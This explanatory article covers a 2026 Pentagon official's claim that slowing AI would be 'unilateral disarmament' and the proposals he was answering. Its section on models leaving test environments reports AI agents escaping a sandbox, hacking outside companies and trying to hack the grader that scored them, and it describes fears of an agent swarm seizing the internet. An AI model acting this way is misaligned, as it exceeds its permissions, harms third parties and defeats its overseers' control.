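# Cameron Stanley's argument that slowing AI would be "unilateral disarmament" (September 2026)

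## Stanley, his office and the Pentagon's position before September 2026

On 23 September 2026, Cameron Stanley, the chief digital and artificial intelligence officer of the US Department of Defense, rejected calls to slow AI development. He said, "Unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach" (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, in the trade publication Defense One).

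The refusal was in line with what Pentagon officials had said since 2023. But those officials mostly talked about how fast the armed forces adopt AI, while the people asking for a slower pace mostly worried about how fast companies build new models. People often confused the two subjects, and a few definitions help to distinguish them.

### The terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In the United States, private companies such as Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI train these models, and the Pentagon buys access to them. A slowdown is any deliberate reduction in the pace of frontier AI development, from a delay of one training run to a general halt. A pause is a slowdown in which a given activity, such as training, stops completely for a time. People who propose slowing AI usually worry that its capabilities are advancing too fast for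 most institutions, including governments, to keep up. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, opens with this worry.

Adoption means putting existing AI models to use, not developing more capable ones. An army can speed up adoption even in a year when no company trains a new model. It can also fall behind while its country's AI companies make rapid progress, which is roughly what critics of the Pentagon say happened for most of the past decade.

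Unilateral disarmament is giving up weapons or military advantage without the rival doing the same. The phrase comes from the Cold War debate over nuclear weapons. In Britain, the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, launched in 1958, wanted the country to give up its bomb whatever the Soviet Union did. The Labour Party's conference backed this position in 1960 against its leader's wishes, then reversed the vote a year later. The best-known argument against it came from the Labour politician Aneurin Bevan, who told the party's 1957 conference that renouncing the bomb would send a British foreign secretary "naked into the conference chamber". He meant that a country that has already given up its weapons has little left to trade for the other side's.

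Americans more often used the phrase as an accusation. The nuclear freeze campaign of the early 1980s asked Washington and Moscow to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons together, with checks on both sides. Opponents still attacked it as a step towards unilateral disarmament. An American official who uses the phrase may therefore be describing a one-sided proposal accurately, or presenting a two-sided proposal as one-sided.

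Before Stanley spoke, CIA director John Ratcliffe had said it would not be out of place to call AI's capabilities "akin to digital nuclear weapons", according to an August 2026 New York Times article that ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*. The article also notes that only states held nuclear weapons in the early Cold War and that the basic technology has changed little in 80 years, while private companies build AI, sell it to nearly anyone and update many of the strongest models weekly. "Disarmament" is therefore an odd fit in one respect, since the Pentagon does not own most of the technology it would be giving up.

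### The office and its place in the Pentagon

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, also the abbreviation for its head's title) exists to get data and AI tools into use across the US military. The Pentagon formed it in late 2021 by merging several organisations, including the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, according to the trade outlet MeriTalk. It became the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026 (Soldier Systems Daily, 2026).

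The office's best-known product is GenAI.mil, an internal platform that gives the department's staff access to commercial AI models. It opened on 9 December 2025, and its first model was a government version of Google's Gemini, according to the CDAO's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025). ("Department of War" is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.) The office also runs the War Data Platform, a data store for warfighting. Since March 2026 it has overseen the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that merges military data and helps commanders find and strike targets.

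Until August 2025 the head of the CDAO reported directly to the deputy secretary of defense, the department's second-ranking official. On 14 August, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg moved the office under Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that some former officials worried the move would look like a demotion. Feinberg instead presented it as a way to carry out the White House's instruction to drive AI adoption, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). The CDAO (2025) said publicly that the change would speed up the department's move to AI. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later gathered more of the Pentagon's innovation bodies around Michael, who is also the department's chief technology officer. The Department of War's *Overhaul of the DoW’s Innovation Ecosystem*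 lists the CDAO among them, along with DARPA, the military's advanced research agency.

Radha Iyengar Plumb, who had run the CDAO, and Michael Horowitz, also a former Pentagon official, criticised the move in *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* (2025). They argued that placing the office inside a research organisation would signal to the military that AI was still an experiment, and would push the office's work back into slow budget and administrative channels. They wanted the department to "push the go button" and held that "the real U.S.-China AI race is about adoption". They pointed to a command-and-control programme, led by the CDAO, that had gone from widespread criticism to a minimum working version in eighteen months and worldwide deployment six months after that. If they are right, slow procurement could hurt the military more than a delay in the next generation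 of models, though they do not draw that inference themselves.

### Cameron Stanley

Hegseth named Stanley to the post on 12 January 2026, in a speech at SpaceX's headquarters in Texas. Douglas Matty had held the job from April to December 2025, and Andrew Mapes had filled in since then. MeriTalk describes Stanley as a graduate of the US Air Force Academy. Lopez's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, a Pentagon news story, describes him as an Air Force veteran.

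The fullest account of Stanley's earlier career is *Cameron Stanley*, a profile by the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group critical of people who move between government and industry. From 2007 Stanley worked as a consultant at Booz Allen Hamilton, supporting DARPA, and then spent five years as an energy technology analyst at a research contractor. In the mid-2010s he joined the Defense Department to work on countering improvised bombs and similar threats, and spent part of that time as a liaison to the United Kingdom. In 2020 he became science adviser to US Southern Command, where he drafted its plan for using AI.

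His career in defence intelligence began in 2021, when he took over Project Maven, which the Pentagon had started in 2017 to identify objects in drone video with machine learning. From 2022 to 2024 he was chief data officer to the under secretary for intelligence and security. He then joined Amazon Web Services to help US intelligence agencies move to its cloud and adopt AI. His official CDAO biography, *Cameron Stanley*, gives the same outline and describes his present role as speeding up the department's "adoption of data, analytics, and artificial intelligence".

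For most of the last several years, Stanley's job has been to get working tools to soldiers and analysts. His record does not involve frontier development, with one exception, which the Revolving Door Project documents. The civil rights organisation NAACP had sued xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, alleging that the gas turbines at its data centre near Memphis broke the Clean Air Act. Stanley filed a declaration supporting the government's effort to intervene and have the case dismissed. He stated that xAI's model Grok was one of four frontier models "currently capable of supporting national security applications", and that any limit on the data centre's energy supply would impair the department's ability to carry out its mission. He was already treating a constraint on a private company's computing power as a loss to the armed forces, which is close to the reasoning of his September remark.

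### Sherman's refusal in 2023

The first prominent call for a pause came in March 2023, in an open letter whose signatories included Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. They asked AI laboratories for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model.

On 24 May, at an intelligence conference in St. Louis, the Pentagon's chief information officer, John Sherman, rejected the idea of a pause in AI development. He said he knew that "some have advocated for taking a knee for six months", but his answer was "No" for both the Department of Defense and the intelligence community. Demarest (2023) reported in *Pentagon won’t pause pursuit of AI, CIO Sherman says* that his reason was the risk of ceding AI supremacy to China or Russia.

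Sherman's answer only partly addressed the letter. The signatories had asked a handful of companies to stop training the very largest models for six months, but they had not asked the Pentagon to stop using AI. Most of the Pentagon's AI work in 2023 was very different from GPT-4. Demarest cites a federal watchdog's count of at least 685 AI projects under way there in early 2021, several of them connected to weapons systems such as a new Army fighting vehicle. The pause would have affected almost none of this work. When he rejected it, Sherman also promised that the United States would apply AI responsibly and in keeping with "our democratic values". His successors under President Trump spoke about this rather differently.

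### The January 2026 strategy

On 9 January 2026, three days before he announced Stanley's appointment, Hegseth signed a memorandum setting out the department's AI strategy. Addressing senior leaders and commanders, he called military AI "a race for the foreseeable future" and concluded that "speed wins" (Department of War, 2026). He also used the phrase "AI arms race" in a paragraph on software architecture, to explain why the department must be able to swap out components as quickly as commercial firms do.

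In the sentence of the memorandum most relevant to a slowdown, Hegseth told the department to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". Alignment is the degree to which an AI system does what the people responsible for it intend. Advocates of a slowdown usually think imperfect alignment in very capable systems is the larger danger and that more time would help to reduce it. Hegseth gave no argument for his ranking. He told the department to "internalize" it and to approach risk trade-offs in general "as if we were at war".

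Much of the rest concerns Stanley's office, the CDAO. Hegseth ordered it to support seven "pace-setting projects", including GenAI.mil and others on drone swarms, battle-management agents and simulation. The office was to measure how quickly each project deployed and report monthly. Officials who refused its requests for data had seven days to justify the refusal. A "Barrier Removal Board" would meet monthly, with authority to waive any requirement that Congress had not written into law. Within 180 days, contracts for AI services were to allow "any lawful use", so suppliers could not impose their own limits.

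He also told the CDAO to arrange with suppliers for the newest models to reach the armed forces within 30 days of public release. This adoption target ties the military's progress to the commercial release schedule. A slowdown would seem to make the target easier to meet, since there would be fewer new models to install, but if the companies stop improving their models, the Pentagon's stop improving too. An official with that target therefore has reason to think a slowdown in Silicon Valley would hold back his own work.

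Hegseth claimed a US lead in "integrating this technology" into the military. He listed model innovation and computing power separately, as advantages to exploit. Here too, he was describing primarily a race to adopt AI.

### Stanley before Congress, and a note of caution from the field

In March 2026, during his first months in office, Stanley told an industry conference that the department was moving from "strategic enablement" to delivery, according to GovCon Wire's *War Dept Shifting From AI Strategic Enablement to Delivery Focus, Says CDAO* (2026). On 14 May, he testified before a subcommittee of the House Armed Services Committee.

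In *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026) drew heavily on the war with Iran, which had begun at the end of February and which the Pentagon calls Operation Epic Fury. He wrote that the Maven Smart System and the War Data Platform had enabled US forces to strike more than 13,000 targets within weeks. His figures for the gain in speed are hard to reconcile, though he may have been describing different steps of the process. On one page targeting timelines shrink "from days into seconds", and on the next the time to synchronise targeting falls "from weeks to hours". GenAI.mil had passed 1.2 million users, and staff had deployed more than 60,000 AI agents through it.

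He said nothing to the subcommittee about slowing AI, but he described the rivalry with China. He wrote that experts estimated the Chinese state had put between $150 billion and $300 billion or more into the energy and computing that AI needs over recent decades, compared with tens of billions in coordinated US federal investment. The comparison leaves out private money. A few pages earlier, Stanley had put American companies' capital spending on AI infrastructure at more than $400 billion in 2025 alone. Including that spending changes the comparison considerably, but he gave no figure for Chinese companies, so the full balance cannot be worked out from his statement.

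In the same testimony, he said the US military excelled at "adoption and fielding" and that adversaries could win only by controlling the production of AI. He proposed producing more of it at home. The department would build computing centres on its own land, the largest drawing 100 megawatts or more, to train very large models on classified data. So by May 2026 the Pentagon had some ambition to develop models as well as use them, and a general halt to large training runs would have applied to its own plans as well as the companies'.

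Some of the people who would use these tools sounded more cautious. At a special forces conference in Tampa that month, Admiral Frank Bradley, head of US Special Operations Command, said troops must be "very careful" about how they bring AI into the use of lethal force. He could imagine a future in which AI determines what to hit, but people would first need confidence that it would "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered". AP's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026) contrasted his words with Hegseth's push for speed.

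The story contains a little less dissent than its headline suggests. Bradley is the only commander in it who plainly urges restraint. Two senior colleagues at his command talked about using AI for paperwork and dull tasks, and one added that it should enhance operators' judgement, not replace it. The head of Air Force Special Operations Command had spoken approvingly to Congress about "bots" that rewrote top secret intelligence at a lower classification within seconds. Helen Toner of Georgetown University, a former member of OpenAI's board, told AP that the public tends to underestimate how cautiously the US military treats new technology, because commanders want to avoid friendly fire and civilian deaths as well as to win. None of this is an argument for slowing frontier development. Bradley was concerned with when to trust a system in combat, and an officer could fully share that concern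 and still want the best possible models as soon as they exist.

### The June 2026 directives

In May President Trump called off the signing of an executive order on AI hours before the ceremony. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want anything to "get in the way of that lead". The draft order would have required companies to submit their models to the government for a safety review. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, Trump was won over by the objection that a 90-day review would give Chinese competitors an advantage.

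The order that Trump did sign, on 2 June, is much lighter. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's signals intelligence and code-breaking arm, decides which systems count as "covered frontier models" based on their ability to carry out cyber operations. This definition is narrower than the ordinary meaning of "frontier model". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and Trump added a clause saying it must not be read as a licensing requirement.

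Three days later Trump signed a second directive, on AI in the military and intelligence agencies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) commits the administration to "accelerate the development and use of AI for national security applications" under four headings: adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Under adoption, agencies are to make the most advanced frontier models available to their staff "without delay". Under assurance, they must ensure that the systems they adopt are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and test them accordingly. Trump also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons and told agencies to prioritize research on making AI more controllable.

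Readers disagreed about which half mattered. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, an article for the Arms Control Association, read the two directives together as a turn away from the hands-off approach of 2025, and attributed the change partly to evidence of AI models getting around their safeguards. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) takes the opposite view, presenting the memorandum as a shift from governance first to adoption first. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, is harsher still and dismisses the language on civil liberties as lip service. The White House's own *Fact Sheet* (2026) emphasizes adoption, describing the memorandum as a way to put the best AI into the hands of "warfighters" and the Biden-era directive it replaced as a burden on adoption.

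Klare has a point about the direction of policy, since Trump's earlier orders contained little comparable to the testing rules or the NSA's new role. But the caution in both documents applies to the release and use of models. Trump set no limit on how large a model companies may train or how soon they may follow it with another. The Pentagon could therefore comply fully with the June directives and still oppose a slowdown.

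The administration was more afraid that companies would interfere with military AI, so one clause requires agencies to ensure that no company can, without the government's knowledge and approval, disable, degrade or materially alter an AI system that the armed forces depend on. The clause arose from a dispute with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.

### "Unilateral disarmament" in August 2026

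In February 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Hegseth that the company wanted assurances about the use of its models for domestic surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth refused, and the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk" and banned its products from military use. About two months later Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. The Pentagon's own ban now kept it from using what might be the most powerful new cyberweapon available, and one former official told the New York Times that "panic set in".

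Despite the ban, the NSA kept using versions of Mythos on what officials called an "experimental" basis, to test the US military's defences and to look for openings in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. In mid-July the Air Force told contractors to remove Anthropic's products from weapons and control software by 1 September, but within a month it told them they could disregard the instruction for the time being. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that a senior US official who had recently left government said shutting off Mythos would have amounted to "unilateral disarmament".

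The former official was talking about a tool the NSA was already using. An American government ban on it would have left the United States with less than before while its rivals kept what they had, which is close to the Cold War sense of "unilateral disarmament". A month later, Stanley applied the same words to a slower pace of development, under which the armed forces would keep every model they already had but wait longer for the next one. The former official had used the phrase in August to criticize the Pentagon's own policy, whereas Stanley, a Pentagon official, used it to criticize people outside the department.

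## The calls to slow AI that Stanley was answering

Between late July and mid-September 2026, several people and groups called for slower AI development, but they wanted different things. More than 1,300 employees of AI companies wanted the US government to prepare ways to slow AI in case that became necessary. A researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic raised the possibility of a temporary ban on improving models. Anthropic's chief executive proposed slowing down without halting, and the heads of three rival companies backed him. Whether any of these proposals amounted to "unilateral disarmament" depends on who would have slowed down, what they would have slowed, and whether China would have had to do the same.

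### Models that left their test environments

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) had escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked into at least two outside companies, including Modal Labs and Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for AI developers. The agents were trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity evaluation, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). About a week later Anthropic announced that its models had also gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their evaluations, PBS reported. By 11 August a Meta model had also hacked another company, according to Chan and Ortutay's *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (2026).

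Nobody was hurt in the OpenAI incident, and the financial damage was small. The agents were taking a test of hacking ability, so their attempts to hack were unsurprising. People in the industry worried more that the agents had attacked real companies nobody had told them to attack, and that one of the world's leading AI developers had failed to contain them.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and until then a leading advocate of faster AI development, said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". Soon afterwards he said on a podcast, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development", because he thought society needed time to harden itself against what the new models could do.

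### The workers' appeal of 28 July

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of more than a dozen AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatures on the first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*), and Willison later put the number at 1,324. The signatories worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies, and included senior people such as Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reprinted the letter in his newsletter (thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*), called it the most important open letter in years.

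The signatories started from the companies' own belief that they could be close to automating AI research. They wrote that nobody can easily predict how much this would speed up progress, and they saw a real possibility of AI developing faster than people can understand or control it. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they therefore asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. They also wanted the government to promote an international effort to set the pace at which companies develop more advanced systems.

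Much of the coverage turned this into a call to slow down immediately. ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN story, describes the signatories as urging the government to slow AI so that safety measures can catch up. The headline of 凤凰网's *1100名AI巨头员工联名上书，要求美国放慢AI发展速度* (2026) likewise says that 1,100 employees demanded that the United States slow AI development, but the article, a summary of a Bloomberg report, correctly describes a mechanism for use when needed.

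A government that prepares a way to slow AI gives up nothing until it uses it, and the signatories wanted the pace to be an international matter. So their appeal was about as far from the unilateral disarmament Stanley described as any proposal that summer. It would come closer only if Washington built the tools and used them on American companies even though other countries had stayed out.

Google answered the letter with a general statement about developing AI safely. OpenAI and Anthropic did not comment on the first day, but both had endorsed the letter by the time Mowshowitz wrote. By then, Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had each called for a new international body to review frontier models and set standards for them.

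### Zuckerberg's case for building faster

On the day the letter came out, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued the opposite in the Wall Street Journal. He wanted the US government to focus on speeding up domestic AI development rather than restricting it, and thought the benefits of spreading AI widely outweighed the risks "by quite a margin", according to Quartz (2026). Two weeks later, in a 6,500-word essay, he called the concentration of AI the biggest risk. Someone who holds that view has reason to distrust a slowdown that a few leading companies arrange among themselves.

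Zuckerberg also had an answer to the workers' main concern, recursive self-improvement, which is the use of AI to build the next generation of AI. He assumes that once models can improve themselves, every competitive company will have to devote a large amount of computing power to that process or fall behind. He proposes that Meta, its rivals and the cloud companies build enough capacity to keep up in this race and still direct the "significant majority" of AI towards people's own goals. A reporter for Sources, a technology newsletter, described this as a proposal to outbuild the race, not to stop it. The proposal addresses who benefits from the computing power, but it does much less to address the fear that self-improvement will get out of hand, because more capacity would presumably speed that up too.

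### Coxon's resignation on 8 September

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. On the evening of 8 September, California time, he posted seven messages on the social network X. The first had 169 million views within five days.

Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, though reports differed on whether he still worked there. Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher’s AI Warning* (2026), a Bloomberg story about the Pentagon's first reaction, calls him "an Anthropic PBC engineer" in one paragraph and an "ex-Anthropic engineer" in the next. His first post, reproduced in *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026), begins, "I resigned from Anthropic today." The post's time stamp, just after midnight on 9 September, also shows that *Anthropic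 researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) put the announcement a day too early, on the Monday.

Reports of Coxon's forecast are even less accurate. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", but he gave no probability. The 10% figure often attached to his name comes from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and was still working there. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct, and gave his own estimate of a more than 10% chance that AI kills all humans "within the next decade". Newspapers soon confused the two men. In Népszava's *A Pentagon szerint nemzetbiztonsági érdek, hogy az USA megnyerje az AI-versenyt* (2026), a Hungarian article on the Pentagon's position, a former Anthropic employee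 gives a 10% chance of extinction within ten years. The two timeframes also differ, since the end of the decade was little more than three years away and Hubinger's estimate covered ten.

Hubinger's number is a personal estimate, but it is not extreme for the field. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts, the typical respondent put the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad at 5%, and at 10% when asked specifically about losing control of advanced AI. The survey is evidence that many researchers take the danger seriously, but it can't establish how large the danger is.

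Coxon's proposals got less attention than his warning. Calcalistech's *Gambling with our lives* quotes most of the thread. He thought "warning shots like the Hugging Face attack" had made agreements on pace between American companies more viable. He did not think the world was on track to prevent a global race, though, and wrote that doing so might require "costly actions such as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". This pause was the most drastic measure that anyone in this group mentioned. But Coxon raised it as a possible way to stop a global race, and an American ban alone would hardly do that.

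Critics questioned how much Coxon knew. The political scientist Ian Bremmer was surprised that he had reached so definite a conclusion after "six weeks on the job" at Anthropic. Others pointed out that the Wall Street Journal had published an exclusive interview minutes before the first post, so the release was clearly planned. But according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon left two months before his equity would have vested and said he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's value. Support from people still at the companies probably matters more than any of this. Samuel Marks, another team leader at Anthropic, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned. He thought companies kept building anyway because of commercial pressure and the fear of less responsible competitors.

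Senator Bernie Sanders was already drafting a bill to pause AI development before Coxon posted anything, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), which compares Coxon's thread with the essay Amodei published four days later. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, urged countries that week to put "cast-iron guarantees" of AI safety in place (Fortune, 2026). A US law pausing AI development, with no equivalent in China, would fit Stanley's phrase "unilateral disarmament" better than anything the company heads proposed.

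### Amodei's proposal of 12 September

Amodei had once made Stanley's argument himself. Puel (2026) recalls in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)* that in January 2026 Amodei considered AI an existential risk but thought it basically impossible to slow down, because autocracies would carry on if democracies stopped. On 12 September he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." The essay's title echoes the workers' letter.

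He gave two reasons for changing his mind. First, he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building AI, and that this could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. The second reason was the Hugging Face incident. He said the agents behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective", attacking targets unrelated to their task, sacrificing themselves for the group and trying to hack into the "grader", the system that scored them. He argued that a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could do catastrophic damage. He worried that within six to twelve months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

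He presents that forecast as his opinion. It depends on capabilities rising quickly while alignment stays about where it was in July, which is the situation a slowdown is meant to prevent. Both of his reasons concern the danger of going fast, and neither makes an autocracy more likely to slow down, so his objection from January still needed an answer.

The answer he gave is a plan in three steps:

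1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, ongoing access like that of an employee. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once and without conditions.
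2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress".
3. The United States and other democracies try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible, and take seriously the difficulty of verification.

He added that the steps need not come strictly in order. Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown*, reports that the first step would give evaluators offices, access badges and company laptops. OpenAI made the same commitment.

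Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take the time they needed to align and safeguard a model, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. He did not set a date, a maximum rate or a fixed length of time, but he wrote that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time to work on alignment.

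He also explained why he had seen little sense in a pause in 2023. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers had little to study. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models give researchers plenty to work on. This is a reasonable answer to people who ask what a delay would be good for, though it depends on the companies spending the extra time on alignment.

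The only step Anthropic promised to take alone was letting evaluators in. Puel considers this the first time an AI company had committed to unilateral measures, and calls the measures modest. Letting evaluators in does not in itself slow anything down. The slowdown would come in the second step, where Stanley's objection has some force, because American companies would accept limits that did not bind Chinese ones. Amodei wrote that a coordinated approach would give companies time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". If every American company slowed by the same amount, none would lose ground to another, but the lead over China would shrink unless China also slowed or something else held it back.

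Anthropic had long had ideas for holding China back. In a 2025 policy document, it asked the US government to build on existing export controls on advanced chips, and argued that the first nation to develop powerful AI would gain "a decisive strategic advantage". In July 2026 the company also called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. These measures would slow China with or without its agreement. The view that the country with the best AI wins is close to Anthropic's own position in 2025, and "disarmament" is a poor description of the company's later position because it was willing to combine a slower pace at home with pressure on China.

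Some readers thought Amodei conceded too much to the idea of a race. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but objects that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks which capabilities a country would lead in, by how much and for how long. He also asks how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination, which depends on factories, energy and logistics as well. Finally, he sees a contradiction in fearing that AI will escape human control while assuming that the United States would control the AI it wins with.

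Others doubted that Amodei was the right person to set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that competition can produce a race to the bottom but points out that Anthropic was in the lead and preparing to go public. He asks whether the industry should regulate itself at all. The timing does not prove bad faith, but a company in first place has the least to lose when everyone slows down together. That is a good reason to want someone other than the companies to set the limits.

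The day after the essay appeared, Amodei told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." Coxon also placed hopes in agreements between American companies, which is Amodei's second step, and he raised a ban only as something that might prove necessary. They disagree about whether a private company may responsibly keep building in the meantime. Coxon wrote that nobody should launch such a gamble "from a private company's Slack", the messaging service its staff use. Paddo concludes that the two men agreed on the diagnosis and that Amodei "prescribed the opposite" of what Coxon wanted, which overstates their disagreement.

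### Altman, Musk and Hassabis

Altman replied the same day, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", and Elon Musk of xAI wrote, "Dario is right" (Brewster, 2026, *'Dario is right'*). *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. The fourth was presumably Google DeepMind, since Népszava names Hassabis among those who joined Amodei's call.

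The men had feuded for years, so their agreement was surprising, but it contained few terms. Musk's three words did not commit him to anything specific. The view was not new to him, since he had signed the 2023 pause letter, but he had kept building larger models after signing it.

Altman's position is known in more detail, mostly from other occasions. In the days before Amodei's essay, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements and said it still supported state laws. Pachocki wrote on 6 September that racing towards recursive self-improvement was risky, and that he favoured both voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules for all companies. He also thought that making future AI safe would take more powerful AI, and on 28 August OpenAI had started training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. This is consistent with pacing in Amodei's sense, which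 allows training to continue, so a company could endorse the idea without giving up much.

Hassabis's best-documented proposal remains his July call for an international body to review frontier models and set standards. Zuckerberg did not join the calls to slow AI. By 17 September, Népszava was linking to an article with the headline that he had said no to a brake on AI.

The proposals differed on the points that matter most for Stanley's charge:

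| Proposal | Who would slow | What would slow, and for how long | Trigger | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers' appeal, 28 July | Developers of advanced AI, through an international effort | Development of more advanced systems; no set length | A future need to slow down | Effort meant to cross borders |
| Coxon, 8 September | US companies by agreement; possibly all developers | Improvement of model capabilities; "temporary" | A global race that milder steps fail to prevent | Aim is to prevent a global race |
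| Amodei, step 1 | Anthropic at once, others to follow | Nothing directly; evaluators check the company's safety practices | None; immediate | No condition |
| Amodei, step 2 | Frontier companies in democracies | Rate of capability gains; perhaps a year or two gained | Agreement between companies, with government support | Not bound; Anthropic separately favours chip controls and a crackdown on distillation |
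| Amodei, step 3 | Democracies and authoritarian states | Terms open to negotiation | Agreement between governments | Must agree, with verification |
| Altman, July to September | AI companies in general | Rate of development; no set length | Society's need to adapt to new capabilities | Favours an international oversight body |
| Hassabis, July and September | AI companies in general | Backs a slower pace; no set length | Review against common standards | Favours an international oversight body |
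| Musk, 12 September | As Amodei | As Amodei | As Amodei | As Amodei |
| Zuckerberg, July to September | Nobody | Nothing; build faster | None | Wants faster US development |

Of these proposals, only Amodei's second step would clearly slow American companies under terms that leave China free to continue. Even there, Anthropic wanted to hold China back by other means.

### The antitrust problem and the lawsuit of 18 September

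That second step also faced a legal obstacle. Marks had described how a company that slows down alone loses customers, staff and investors to those that do not. The obvious remedy is for all of them to slow down together, but an agreement to do so would risk violating American competition law.

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts normally treat a deal between rivals to fix prices or limit output as illegal without weighing the reasons for it. A promise by the leading AI companies to improve their models more slowly looks similar, because customers would wait longer for a better product and no company would have to fear that a rival might offer it sooner. Good intentions may not protect the companies. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's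 ban on competitive bidding, though the society had argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The court answered that Congress had already decided in favour of competition and that only Congress could make an exception. Customers who win an antitrust case can collect three times their losses.

Some kinds of cooperation carry more legal risk than others. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) lists joint safety testing, shared information and pooled resources as ways companies could reduce catastrophic risks, and argues that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter even clearly beneficial cooperation. Joint testing is fairly easy to defend because it leaves each company free to release what it likes, but an agreement on the pace of development is much harder to defend. Amodei acknowledged in his essay that some of the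 most useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

He asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering safety talks, while Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one. The two positions are compatible, because a company can let evaluators in, delay a model or tighten its own rules without asking its rivals. It needs permission only when it wants them to promise to do the same.

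Critics saw the request as self-serving. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, dismiss the call for an exemption as "a ruse" and offer their own way of structuring safety talks until the federal government takes the lead. Their suspicion has a sound basis in competition law, since an exemption for a few dominant companies could also help those companies keep smaller rivals out. A narrower exemption and closer official supervision of the talks would weaken that objection.

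On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the AI arm of Musk's SpaceX. They alleged that public support for slowing AI from the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors, according to the Associated Press report *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

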